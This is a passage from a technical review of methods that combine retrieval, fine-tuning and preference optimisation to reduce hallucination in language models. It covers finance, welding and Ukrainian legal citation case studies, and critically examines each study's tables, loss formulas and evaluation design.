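Adding fine-tuning to retrieval lowered all three models' scores by between 4 and 7 points, even with the better version of the fine-tuning, which used ten paraphrases of each passage. When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on only the original passages, its score with retrieval fell to 32.6%, lower than its score with neither retrieval nor fine-tuning.

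The team also ran 30 comparisons on academic subjects such as anatomy and astronomy. Retrieval alone beat retrieval combined with training in 17 of them, lost in 8 and tied in 5. Many of the differences were small, but the results provide no evidence that the gains from the two methods are additive.

The fine-tuning most likely taught the models little that retrieval didn't already supply, and weakened their ability to use the retrieved passages. These are small models from 2023, and the effect may be smaller in stronger ones. SFT on questions and answers could also do less damage than training on raw text, but it caused the same problem in the RAFT experiments.

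### RAFT: practising with irrelevant documents

RAFT, the method of Zhang and colleagues that trains a model with documents in its prompts, starts from the observation that search results usually include irrelevant material. A model that has only ever seen the right document in training has no practice in finding it among others. RAFT therefore builds two types of training example. If $d^*$ is the document that contains the answer and $d_1$ to $d_k$ are irrelevant documents, then

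$$
\begin{aligned}
P\% \text{ of examples:} \quad & (x, d^*, d_1, \dots, d_k) \rightarrow y \\
\text{the rest:} \quad & (x, d_1, \dots, d_k) \rightarrow y
\end{aligned}
$$

In one test question, the model had to name a screenwriter who worked on two films. A model fine-tuned without documents answered with the title of one of the films, although the screenwriter's name was in the prompt. The RAFT model quoted the right passage and gave the name.

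The experiments with Llama 2 7B cover all four conditions. Two of the five tests are HotpotQA, which has questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and Torch Hub, which requires correct calls to a software library (scores in percentages):

| Training | Documents at test time | HotpotQA | Torch Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| None | Yes | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| Questions and answers | No | 6.4 | 84.9 |
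| Questions and answers | Yes | 4.4 | 82.8 |
| RAFT | Yes | 35.3 | 85.0 |

The scores in the first two rows are so low mainly because the untrained model didn't give its answers in the expected form. The results therefore can't show how much retrieval helps, or whether its gains add to those from training. They do show that simply combining the two methods can fail, since giving documents to a model trained without them lowered its score in four of the five tests.

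RAFT avoided that loss, but its advantage over plain fine-tuning varied greatly. On HotpotQA it was 29 points, about 10 of which came from the reasoning in the training answers. On Torch Hub retrieval added practically nothing, and the model may have memorised the library calls it needed.

The best number of irrelevant documents to include in training also varies. Training with only the relevant document often gave worse results, and the best number of irrelevant ones was three for a set of general questions and one for HotpotQA. A developer has to find the number by experiment, ideally with documents that the real search system returns.

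Later projects have adapted the method to their own material. *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) pairs each relevant passage with two irrelevant ones, and adds 300 passages from general documents to 740 technical ones to keep the model from becoming too narrow. The petroleum model was trained in much the same way.

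### Ladder diagrams: retrieval, SFT and DPO

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2025), a Korean team, extended this kind of training with DPO in *Retrieval-Augmented Fine-Tuning With Preference Optimization For Visual Program Generation*. They trained models to write ladder diagrams, a graphical language for programming factory controllers. Each diagram consists of parts such as switches, timers and motor controls, joined by lines.

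Given an instruction, the system finds the most similar instruction in its training data and adds that instruction and its program to the prompt. This is useful because factory programs often reuse the same routines. The model's prompts include such examples during both training and use.

For DPO, the chosen answer $y_w$ is always the correct program. To make the rejected answer $y_l$, the method represents that program as a graph, which, unlike a knowledge graph, does not store facts. It deletes about 10% of the program's parts at random and reconnects the rest, or duplicates one part if the program has fewer than ten. It makes ten damaged versions and keeps the one closest to the original, so the chosen and rejected answers differ by a small, known error.

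The test counts how many of 500 programs match the correct one exactly. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it writes the diagrams as Python-style code:

| Training | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT without retrieval | 54.0 |
| SFT with retrieval | 63.8 |
| SFT with retrieval, using the DPO data as well | 65.2 |
| SFT with retrieval, then DPO on pairs from the model's own answers | 66.2 |
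| SFT with retrieval, then DPO on edited programs | 67.2 |

Retrieval added about 10 points to SFT, and the gain was similar or larger with two other text formats and another base model. The team tested retrieval alone only on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 51.8% in its best configuration. An 8B model with retrieval alone would probably do no better, so the combination very likely outperforms either method alone. This is the clearest success for the combination among these studies.

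DPO raises the score by 3.4 points, but using the 20% of training data set aside for it for more SFT instead gives 1.4 of those points. That leaves 2.0 points, or ten programs, for DPO. The team made this comparison only for the combination of model and format in which DPO had helped most, so the true effect elsewhere could be smaller. Retrieving two examples instead of one added almost as much as DPO (1.8 points) without any preference training.

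Pairs built from the edited programs did slightly better than pairs drawn from the model's own answers, the kind ZhiFangDanTai uses. The difference is only five programs, but editing can also supply errors that seldom appear in a model's own answers.

Kang and colleagues did not measure hallucination directly. An exact match shows that a program is right, but a program that doesn't match could either have a dangerous fault or be a harmless alternative.

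### Finance: rewarding supported facts

Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, trained directly against unfaithful statements. In one of their examples, a retrieved document gave the earnings per share of the distiller Kweichow Moutai as 70.86 yuan on 31 March 2025. The model reported the right amount but dated it 15 May.

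To catch such errors, a separate model, Qwen3-32B, splits each answer into facts with four parts: the company or other entity, the quantity, its value and its date. It then checks each fact against the retrieved documents. If $n$ facts are unsupported, the answer earns a faithfulness reward of

$$r_f = e^{-\eta \min(n, \gamma)}$$

where $\eta$ sets how quickly the reward falls and $\gamma$ limits the penalty. With $\eta = 0.5$ (a value chosen for illustration), one error reduces the reward from 1 to 0.61 and two errors reduce it to 0.37.

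A model could earn this reward with answers that contain very little. The team therefore added a second reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the answer contains at least as many facts as the original model's answer and 0 if it contains fewer. The total reward is the average of the two. During training, the model generates eight answers to each question, and the update makes those with above-average rewards more likely. This form of reinforcement learning needs no reference answers or prior SFT.

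Under this average, a short answer with no errors scores $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$. A long answer always scores higher, however many errors it contains, because $r_f$ never reaches zero. False facts also count towards the required length. A medical or legal system would need a different rule, since leaving out a doubtful statement is often right.

The results were still positive. The team used two test sets, one about shares (FDD) and a broader one from real business questions (FDD-ANT). GPT-4o gave each answer 100 points if it was fully correct, 60 if partially correct and 0 if it had serious errors:

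| Model | Faithfulness, FDD | Faithfulness, FDD-ANT | Facts per answer, FDD | Facts per answer, FDD-ANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 | 80.5 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| Same, after training | 83.6 | 82.1 | 11.7 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.5 | 90.2 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Same, after training | 89.5 | 93.3 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

Faithfulness rose by 1.6 to 3.6 points without the answers becoming shorter, so the gain didn't come from saying less. Without the reward for length, faithfulness improved almost as much, but on FDD the answers had fewer facts than before training. A separate model did the final judging, so the gain wasn't simply a result of learning to score well with the model that gave the rewards.

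Dates remained the main weakness. The team found that 55% of the remaining errors were missing dates that the documents contained, and another 28% were wrong dates.

Specialist training did not guarantee faithfulness. Two existing finance models scored lower on both sets than Qwen3 8B without further training, though they also had different base models. Training specifically to stay close to the documents seems to be what helped. All the systems were given retrieved documents, so the experiment shows what this training adds to retrieval but not what it would do without retrieval.

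*FinGround* (2026) instead checks claims after the model has answered, then rewrites the answer from the evidence. On questions about US company filings, it reduced hallucination by 68% when all systems had equal retrieval and by 78% with its own full pipeline. Comparisons need to hold retrieval constant, as in the 68% result, because better documents can otherwise make the checking look more effective than it is.

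### Which conditions the studies covered

| Study | Neither | Retrieval alone | Training alone | Both | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct choices |
| RAFT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct answers |
| Balaguer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accuracy, judged by GPT-4 |
| Giuffrè and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Factual accuracy, judged by experts |
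| Kang and colleagues | No | Larger model only | Yes | Yes | Exact matches |
| Yin and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | Faithfulness, judged by GPT-4o |

All three studies that ran the full four-way comparison measured whether answers were correct or complete, but none counted false or unsupported statements. Their results can therefore show that a combined system answers more questions correctly, but not that it hallucinates less than retrieval alone.

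The hepatitis C study could have filled this gap most easily, because it had a fine-tuned model, a good retrieval system and experts who looked for hallucinations. Giving the fine-tuned model the ten paragraphs would have completed the comparison. A fair test of the combination would also include a version trained with guideline paragraphs in its prompts.

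## Welding and multi-step questions: preference pairs made with a graph

Kang and colleagues made each rejected ladder diagram by damaging a correct one, so they knew how the two answers in a pair differed. A knowledge graph could give developers similar control over factual answers, because a program can compare each answer with the graph. One project compares answers with a welding graph to look for physical errors. Another uses DPO to train a model to add graph facts to its notes when it answers general questions that take several steps.

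Either method can reduce hallucination only if the chosen answers are more accurate than the rejected ones, not just longer or better written. In several recent datasets, many pairs do not meet this condition.

### A welding graph in the DPO loss

Kulkarni, Sawa and colleagues (2025), in *PKG-DPO*, built a graph of welding knowledge with 156 entities, 423 relations and 15 physical constraints. One relation states that aluminium welding REQUIRES alternating current, and another limits the current in gas tungsten arc welding to between 5 and 500 amperes. The constraints rule out temperatures below absolute zero and efficiencies above 100%. The graph also includes the formula for heat input, the energy that the arc delivers per unit length of weld:

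$$H = \frac{I \, U \, \eta}{v}$$

Here $I$ is the current, $U$ the voltage, $\eta$ the efficiency and $v$ the speed of the torch. At 200 amperes, 20 volts, an efficiency of 0.8 and 5 millimetres per second, the heat input is 640 joules per millimetre. A program can flag an answer that states these settings but gives a different heat input.

The team added a graph term to the DPO loss:

$$
\begin{aligned}
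\mathcal{L} &= \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{PKG}} \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PKG}} &= \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_1 V(y) + \lambda_2 (1 - C(y)) + \lambda_3 (1 - R(y))\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

$V(y)$ adds up the physical violations in an answer, weighted by severity. $C(y)$ is the share of the answer's entities that appear in the graph, and $R(y)$ is the average confidence of the chains of relations that connect them. The constants $\alpha$ and $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_3$ set the balance between the terms. If every $\lambda$ is 1, an answer with $V = 0.5$, $C = 0.8$ and $R = 0.6$ has a graph loss of 1.1. Without any violations, the loss would be 0.6.

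As printed, however, the graph term can't train the model. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over answers in a fixed dataset, and $V$, $C$ and $R$ depend only on the text of those answers, which doesn't change with the model's parameters. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PKG}}$ is therefore zero, which leaves ordinary DPO with a smaller step. The violations would affect training only if the model wrote new answers during training and lost reward for errors, as in the financial system of Yin and colleagues, or if the graph scores changed the weight of each pair. Kulkarni and colleagues attach graph scores to both answers in every pair, so they may have used them as weights, but they don't describe this step or give values for the constants.

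### What the welding pairs teach

The dataset has just over 10,000 pairs, which the team used to train Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Experts rated the answers on criteria such as metallurgical accuracy and technical precision. One pair answers a question about how the shielding gas affects the stability of the arc (both answers are shortened here):

| Label | Answer | Score out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
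| Chosen | Argon ionises easily (15.76 eV), which gives a stable arc. Helium (24.59 eV) gives a hotter arc but needs a higher voltage. Adding 25% helium to argon raises the arc temperature by 500–800°C. | 18 |
| Rejected | Argon is easier to ionise, so the arc is stable. Helium makes it hotter. Mixtures combine the benefits of both. | 11 |

The rejected answer contains no physical error. The full chosen answer is more than twice as long and has more numbers, and the recorded reason for preferring it is its quantitative detail and explanation of the physics. The other two pairs in the paper's appendix follow the same pattern. A model trained on such pairs learns to write longer answers with more numbers, and it may invent numbers it doesn't know.

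In one of these pairs, the chosen answer is wrong. The question is about the keyhole, a narrow cavity that a powerful laser opens in molten metal. The pressure of the evaporating metal holds the cavity open, but the chosen answer attributes this to radiation pressure of 0.1 to 1 megapascal. Radiation pressure is roughly the beam's intensity divided by the speed of light. At the upper threshold given in the answer, $10^{11}$ watts per square metre, this comes to about 330 pascals, at least 300 times less than the answer claims. The chosen answer still scored 20 out of 20, while the rejected answer, which correctly attributes the cavity to vaporised metal, scored 8.

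### One graph for training and testing

Kulkarni and colleagues compared their method with ordinary DPO, with DPO followed by a rule check, and with KG-DPO, which uses a graph but no physics rules:

| Method | Answers with a violation | Answers with a critical violation | Physics Score | Graph coverage | Parameter accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 23.4% | 8.7% | 0.64 | 42.1% | 35.8% |
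| DPO with rule check | 18.2% | 6.3% | 0.71 | 48.7% | 41.2% |
| KG-DPO | 7.6% | 1.2% | 0.80 | 83.8% | 65.4% |
| PKG-DPO | 6.3% | 1.4% | 0.89 | 78.9% | 73.1% |

PKG-DPO's headline result is 17% fewer violations than KG-DPO, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. The paper doesn't give the number of test questions, and distinguishing the two rates clearly would take about 3,000. PKG-DPO's violation rate is 17.1 points lower than ordinary DPO's, but KG-DPO already achieves 15.8 of those points and does slightly better than PKG-DPO on critical violations. The physics rules therefore do little to reduce violations further, though the gains in Physics Score and parameter accuracy are larger.

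The same graph scored the training pairs and checked the test answers for violations. Experts also assessed some answers, but the paper doesn't report their verdicts separately. Lower violation rates therefore show that the model's answers agree better with the graph, not necessarily that they are more accurate. A program that checks these rules would probably miss the error about radiation pressure, and an answer without numbers can't break a numerical limit. The graph can also be too strict, since welders sometimes use direct current on aluminium with helium as the shielding gas, which a strict reading of the REQUIRES relation would count as an error.

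It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from training. Kulkarni and colleagues report that graph reasoning makes the system about 15% slower to answer, which suggests that the system also uses the graph when answering. If it removes invalid statements before the user sees them, violations will fall whatever the model has learned. The paper has no results for Phi-3-mini before DPO, or for the trained model without the graph.

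### Training the notes for multi-step questions

*KG-Infused RAG* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers general question answering, not a specialist domain. Its graph contains about 21 million Wikidata triples, and its documents come from Wikipedia. A typical multi-step question is whether the directors of *Jaws* and *Casino Royale* come from the same country.

The system first finds the three entities whose descriptions best match the question. A language model selects the relevant relations of each entity, follows them to new entities and repeats the process. For the film question, this could lead from *Jaws* to Steven Spielberg and then to the United States. The model summarises the selected facts and uses the summary to write an additional search query. It then writes a note on the Wikipedia passages that the search returns, adds the graph facts to the note, and uses the combined note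 to answer the question.

DPO trains the step that adds graph facts to the note. The enriched note is the context $c$ for the final answer, so $y_w$ and $y_l$ are two versions of $c$. This step is a sensible one to train because a fact lost from the context is hard to recover in the answer.

To make the pairs, Wu and colleagues generated six notes from each input with different sampling settings. GPT-4o-mini was given the original note and the graph facts, and picked the best and worst of the six. The criteria were how well each note included the facts, whether it distorted them, and whether it was relevant, coherent and true to the original. The team discarded unclear cases, leaving 2,909 pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 2,461 for Qwen2.5-7B.

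The table gives the average of three measures of correctness, in percentages, except for StrategyQA, where it gives accuracy:

| Test | Llama, ordinary RAG | Llama, graph | Llama, graph + DPO | Qwen, ordinary RAG | Qwen, graph | Qwen, graph + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 33.4 | 34.8 | 37.1 | 36.0 | 39.4 | 37.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 29.1 | 33.5 | 42.9 | 30.4 | 41.8 | 42.4 |
| MuSiQue | 5.1 | 12.1 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
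| Bamboogle | 21.1 | 25.0 | 29.9 | 24.7 | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| StrategyQA | 66.2 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 72.8 |

DPO improved Llama's results on all five tests. The largest gain, 9.4 points, was on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which also supplied the training questions. With Qwen, the score on HotpotQA fell by 2 points, and the largest gain was on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. DPO probably helps here, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the model and the test.

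The same model writes the search queries, the notes and the answers, so DPO may have improved its note-writing in general and not just its use of graph facts. Testing the DPO-trained model with ordinary RAG would have shown whether it did, but Wu and colleagues tested only the untrained models that way. They also measured correct answers, not unsupported statements.

### Why style gets into the training signal

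The welding pairs reward detail, and a judge like GPT-4o-mini may reward a coherent note as well as an accurate one. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, explain why a model picks up such features. They use a simplified model in which each answer has a list of features, such as correctness and length, and the language model has an adjustable weight for each one. If $\Delta\phi$ is the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected answer, and $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights since training began, the DPO loss becomes

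$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \, \tilde\theta^{\top} \Delta\phi)\big]$$

At the start $\tilde\theta$ is zero, so the first update moves the weights in the direction $\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$. Each weight changes in proportion to the average difference in its feature.

Suppose the chosen answer is longer in 90% of pairs and shorter in 10%. If longer counts as 1 and shorter as −1, the average difference in length is 0.8. If the chosen answer is also more accurate in 30% of pairs and equally accurate in the rest, the average difference in accuracy is 0.3. Training then at first strengthens the preference for length almost three times as fast as the preference for accuracy. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because the averages stay the same. A feature with an average difference of zero can also gain weight if it correlates with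 accuracy across pairs.

One remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in style, and label one answer in each pair "chosen" at random. Training on a tie weakens the model's preference for one style over the other, and has no effect if the model has no preference. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties on which the model's preference is strongest. This reduced the model's reliance on style about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

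Which model wrote an answer can also become a cue. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes this problem in datasets where the same strong model writes every chosen answer and the same weak model writes every rejected one. This setup is convenient, but the trained model may simply learn to imitate the strong model's style.

### When the rejected answer is also correct

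Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, measured how often preference pairs differ only in style. They first trained models on texts about a set of stories or about facts that change over time. They then paired a reference answer, as the chosen one, with the model's own answer, as the rejected one. They used GPT-5-mini to judge whether the rejected answer was factually correct.

The rejected answer was correct in about two thirds of the 52,582 pairs about stories and in 85% of the 387,287 pairs about changing facts. In one pair, the question is how a lonely survivor reacts to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. Both answers correctly say that its grandeur feels hollow to him without other people. The rejected answer is just longer and worded differently, but ordinary DPO would still make it less likely.

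Discarding such pairs doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining pairs have the same difference in style. Yamamoto and Kawahara instead reverse the preference in the style-only pairs and give them less weight. If a share $p$ of the $N$ pairs has a factually wrong rejected answer, the weight of each reversed pair is

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The $Np$ factual pairs push the model toward the style of the reference answers, and the $N(1-p)$ reversed pairs push it back with weight $w$, so the net push is $Np - wN(1-p) = 0$. With two factual pairs and three reversed pairs, for example, $w$ is $2/3$ and the net push is $2 - 3 \times 2/3 = 0$. The calculation assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair, and it holds only for the average update at the start of training.

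The results on changing facts show how much damage style-only pairs can do. One item is about the footballer Brian Kidd, who played for Manchester United until 1974 and then for Arsenal, and the model has to name the right club for a given period. The table shows accuracy in percentages:

| Base model | Style-only pairs | Before DPO | After ordinary DPO | After style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
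| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 88.5 | 73.8 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87 | 84.4 | 48.5 | 89.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 27 | 68.4 | 67.3 | 91.6 |

Ordinary DPO did the most harm where style-only pairs were most common, and hardly any where most of the rejected answers were wrong.

The improvement on questions about the stories was much smaller. Accuracy was 56.2% before DPO, and ordinary DPO never clearly improved it, even after the team removed the style-only pairs. Style-debiased DPO reached 59.2% at its best point in training, but choosing that point by looking at test results makes the method look better than it would be in use. At the end of training, its average over three runs was 56.8%, barely above the starting point.

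The correction also didn't remove the effect of style. On the changing facts, Llama's average answer grew from 6 words to 272, and 18% of answers exceeded 1,000 words, mostly because the model repeated itself. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right fact and nothing that contradicted it. Medical or engineering answers would need a stricter test, because any added claim could be false. The models also answered without retrieval, so the experiment doesn't show whether the correction improves faithfulness to a graph summary.

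ZhiFangDanTai's preference pairs have an advantage here because one model wrote both answers in each pair, but Zhang and colleagues don't report in how many pairs the answers differ factually.

### Reversing pairs that prefer the false answer

Sometimes the chosen answer is the less accurate one, as in the laser example. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes F-DPO for such cases. If people prefer a confident answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital over the plain answer "Canberra", F-DPO swaps the labels before training.

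It also gives more weight to pairs with a factual difference. If $m$ is the difference between the two log ratios in the DPO loss, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta (m - \lambda \Delta h)\big)$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 if both answers have the same label. The recommended value of $\lambda$ is 100. With $\beta = 0.1$ (a value chosen for illustration), ordinary DPO gives a new pair a weight of 0.5 in the update, which falls below 0.01 once $m$ reaches 50. F-DPO gives a factual pair a weight of almost 1 at the start, and the weight is still 0.99 when $m$ is 50. The model therefore keeps learning from factual pairs long after ordinary DPO would have nearly stopped.

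Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models on 45,000 pairs, including some in which a language model had inserted errors into correct answers. GPT-4o-mini labelled the training answers and scored the test answers from 0 to 10, and any answer below 5 counted as a hallucination. The table shows hallucination rates in percentages on held-out questions from the same dataset and on AlpacaEval, a separate set of general questions:

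| Model | Held-out, before | Held-out, DPO | Held-out, F-DPO | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
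| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

On the held-out questions, ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models. F-DPO led to less hallucination than ordinary DPO in all seven, though Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than before training. For Qwen2.5-14B, the hallucination rate was 8.0% with ordinary DPO, 3.6% with label swapping alone and 3.2% with the extra weight alone.

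Most of these gains disappeared on AlpacaEval. Hallucination rates fell in four models and rose in three, including Qwen3-8B, which had improved fivefold on the held-out questions. The rates were low to begin with, which left less room for improvement, but the models may also have learned features specific to the training data or to the judge. GPT-4o-mini had no reference answers, and its instructions for labelling the training data were to count vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. Many "factual" pairs may therefore have taught the models to give more detail.

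TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test, provides better evidence because its answers are fixed. Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. This supports correcting the labels, at least for this model and for questions about common misconceptions.

### Accuracy by saying less

DPO can also teach a model to write much shorter answers if developers choose the more accurate answer in every pair. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that accurate answers tend to be shorter, because leaving out a false claim shortens an answer.

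To prevent this, the team generated ten answers to each question and checked their claims with web searches. They picked the pair with the largest gap in precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. The gap had to exceed 10 percentage points, and the two answers' lengths could differ by no more than about 10%. About nine in ten questions produced a suitable pair, so matching the lengths removed little data.

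They then compared this DPO training with SFT alone and with reinforcement learning that rewarded both precision and relevance. These are the averages over six tests for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT + DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT + reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

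With matched lengths, DPO increased precision without reducing the number of supported claims. But a judge model preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. Irrelevant facts may partly explain this. In an early experiment, a model described Leon Wildes as an immigration attorney and then filled the rest of its answer with correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding relevance as well as precision avoided the loss of quality. Developers could apply the same principle to DPO by discarding pairs in which the more accurate answer is less relevant.

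### How to build a pair

These results suggest several checks for anyone making pairs from a graph:

- Use the same question and graph summary $c$ for both answers. The factor $Z$ in the derivation of DPO cancels only if the prompts are identical.
- Keep the lengths within about 10% of each other, and make sure that the chosen answer isn't nearly always the longer or the shorter one.
- Have the same model write both answers in the same format, so that the writer's style doesn't identify the better one.
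- Limit the difference to one fact, and verify both versions against a reliable source. A relation's absence from the graph doesn't prove that it's false.
- Add some ties, in which both answers state the same facts in different styles.

The formula for heat input can supply such a pair. The question gives the settings used earlier, and $c$ contains the formula:

| Label | Answer |
|---|---|
| Chosen $y_w$ | Multiply the current, voltage and efficiency, then divide by the speed. The heat input in joules per millimetre is 640. |
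| Rejected $y_l$ | Multiply the current, voltage and efficiency, then divide by the speed. The heat input in joules per millimetre is 800. |

The wrong figure is what someone would get by forgetting the efficiency. Let $u$ be the words that both answers share before the figure, and $v_w$ and $v_l$ the two endings. The probability of $u$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, c)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, c)} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v_w \mid x, c, u)}{\pi_\theta(v_l \mid x, c, u)}$$

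The same happens for the reference model, so the loss depends only on the figures. *HII-DPO* (2026) uses this design for models that describe images. The two responses in each pair are identical until one sentence, where the rejected version mentions an object that isn't in the picture. Developers should still monitor the probability of "640" during training, because DPO can lower that too.

Automatic changes can also make the task too easy. If the false figure were −5 or 9,000,000, the model could reject it without using the formula. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a study of Ukrainian law that makes pairs by corrupting citations from a verified graph, acknowledges that its task is easier than the reported accuracy suggests. It's better to use the model's own mistakes on practice questions, such as leaving out the efficiency, as the rejected answers.

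## Ukrainian law: when the graph is also the judge

Kulkarni and colleagues used the same welding graph to score their training pairs and to check the test answers. Scoring the same answers against a different graph can show how much such a result depends on the graph. Ovcharov (2026) did this for legal citations in *Citation Grounding*. In the first version, from June, Ovcharov concluded that language models hallucinate 13% to 21% of their citations to Ukrainian law. In August Ovcharov revised the paper under the title *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* and withdrew that conclusion, because the rate mostly reflected how little of the case record the graph had covered.

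### Citation grounding

Ukrainian courts mainly cite articles of legislation, not earlier cases, and their decisions appear in a public register. Ovcharov's companion paper, *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026), describes a program that searched 100.7 million of these decisions for six types of citation. The resulting graph links each decision to every article it cites.

If $C(r)$ is the set of citations in an answer $r$, and $G$ is the graph, the answer's citation grounding is

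$$\text{CG}(r) = \frac{\text{citations in } C(r) \text{ that appear in } G}{\text{all citations in } C(r)}$$

An answer that cites five articles, four of them in the graph, scores 0.8. An answer without citations scores 1 by convention. A model's score is the average over its answers.

This measure tests only whether the cited article exists. A model that cited Article 1 of the Constitution in every answer would get a perfect score. Ovcharov also defined measures of relevance (whether courts cite the article in similar cases) and temporality (whether it was in force at the time), but never calculated either.

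Even as a test of whether cited articles exist, the score is only as accurate as the graph. Suppose a legal code has 100 valid articles and the graph contains 80 of them. A model that cites all 100 equally often and never invents one scores 0.80, so it appears to hallucinate 20% of its citations. A second model invents 10% of its citations, but its real ones are all well-known articles that the graph contains. It scores 0.90 and ranks above the first model.

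If $h$ is the share of citations that a model invents, and $\kappa$ is the share of its real citations that the graph contains, the expected score is

$$\text{CG} = (1 - h)\,\kappa$$

as long as the graph contains no invented articles. The perfect model has $h = 0$ and $\kappa = 0.8$, and the second has $h = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$. The score alone can't show whether a model invented citations or the graph lacked them.

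### The same answers against two graphs

Ovcharov put 100 legal questions to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Pixtral Large, Amazon Nova Pro and Amazon Nova Lite. The first version of the paper described a graph with 502 million citations, but it checked the answers against a table of only 467,000 records. The revision checked the same 400 answers against a much denser graph:

| | Sparse graph | Dense graph |
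|---|---|---|
| Lowest score of the four models | 0.791 | 0.989 |
| Highest score | 0.855 | 0.999 |
| Apparent hallucination rate | 15–21% | 0.1–1.1% |

The apparent hallucination rate fell to about 1% or less although no answer had changed. The order of the four models changed as well.

Another system's answer, also scored against the sparse graph, shows how a real citation could fail. The question was about a suspect's rights on being detained, and the answer six times cited Article 42 of the Criminal Procedure Code, the general article on those rights. Courts tend to cite more specific articles, so Article 42 was missing from the graph. The answer scored 0.65, even though the article is real and addresses the question.

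The original results had looked believable because they were close to published error rates for American legal research tools and the differences between fields of law seemed to make sense. Every model scored 1.00 on constitutional law, for example, while Nova Pro scored 0.46 on family law. Courts cite the Constitution constantly, and Ovcharov notes that family disputes seldom reach the highest courts. Both explanations concern how often courts cite an article, which doesn't show whether a model invented it.

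### Thinning out the dense graph

To test whether coverage was the cause, Ovcharov drew random samples of citation records from the dense graph and scored the answers against each sample. If every record has a probability $p$ of being in the sample, an article that courts have cited $k$ times appears in the smaller graph with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, an article with 100 citations has a 10% chance of appearing, one with 1,000 has a 63% chance, and one with 5,000 has a 99% chance. A small graph therefore mostly shows which articles are cited often.

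When the sample had as many records as the original sparse graph, its scores were within 0.018 of the original ones. Ovcharov matched only the number of records and used no information about which model was more accurate. This is strong evidence that poor coverage caused the low scores. All four models' scores came within 0.05 of their final values at about 9.6 million records, roughly 20 times the size of the sparse graph, and within 0.02 at about 54 million.

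Those thresholds apply only to this collection. The experiment also treats each citation as a separate draw, whereas real collections add whole decisions, often court by court or year by year. A real graph of the same size could therefore contain fewer different articles than a random sample. Nobody can repeat the original sparse check exactly, because a routine update overwrote the graph it used.

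### Could the scores rank the models?

Ovcharov then used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 100 questions from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the scores. This shows how much the results depend on the choice of questions. None of the six possible pairs of the four models differed clearly at the 95% level with any size of graph.

With the sparse graph, the scores of individual answers varied too much to distinguish the models reliably. In most fields of law their standard deviation was between 0.2 and 0.4, so a model's average over 100 questions had a standard error of about 0.03, while the gap between the best and worst models was only 0.064. With the dense graph, 1,104 of the 1,108 citations passed, so the results barely distinguished the models.

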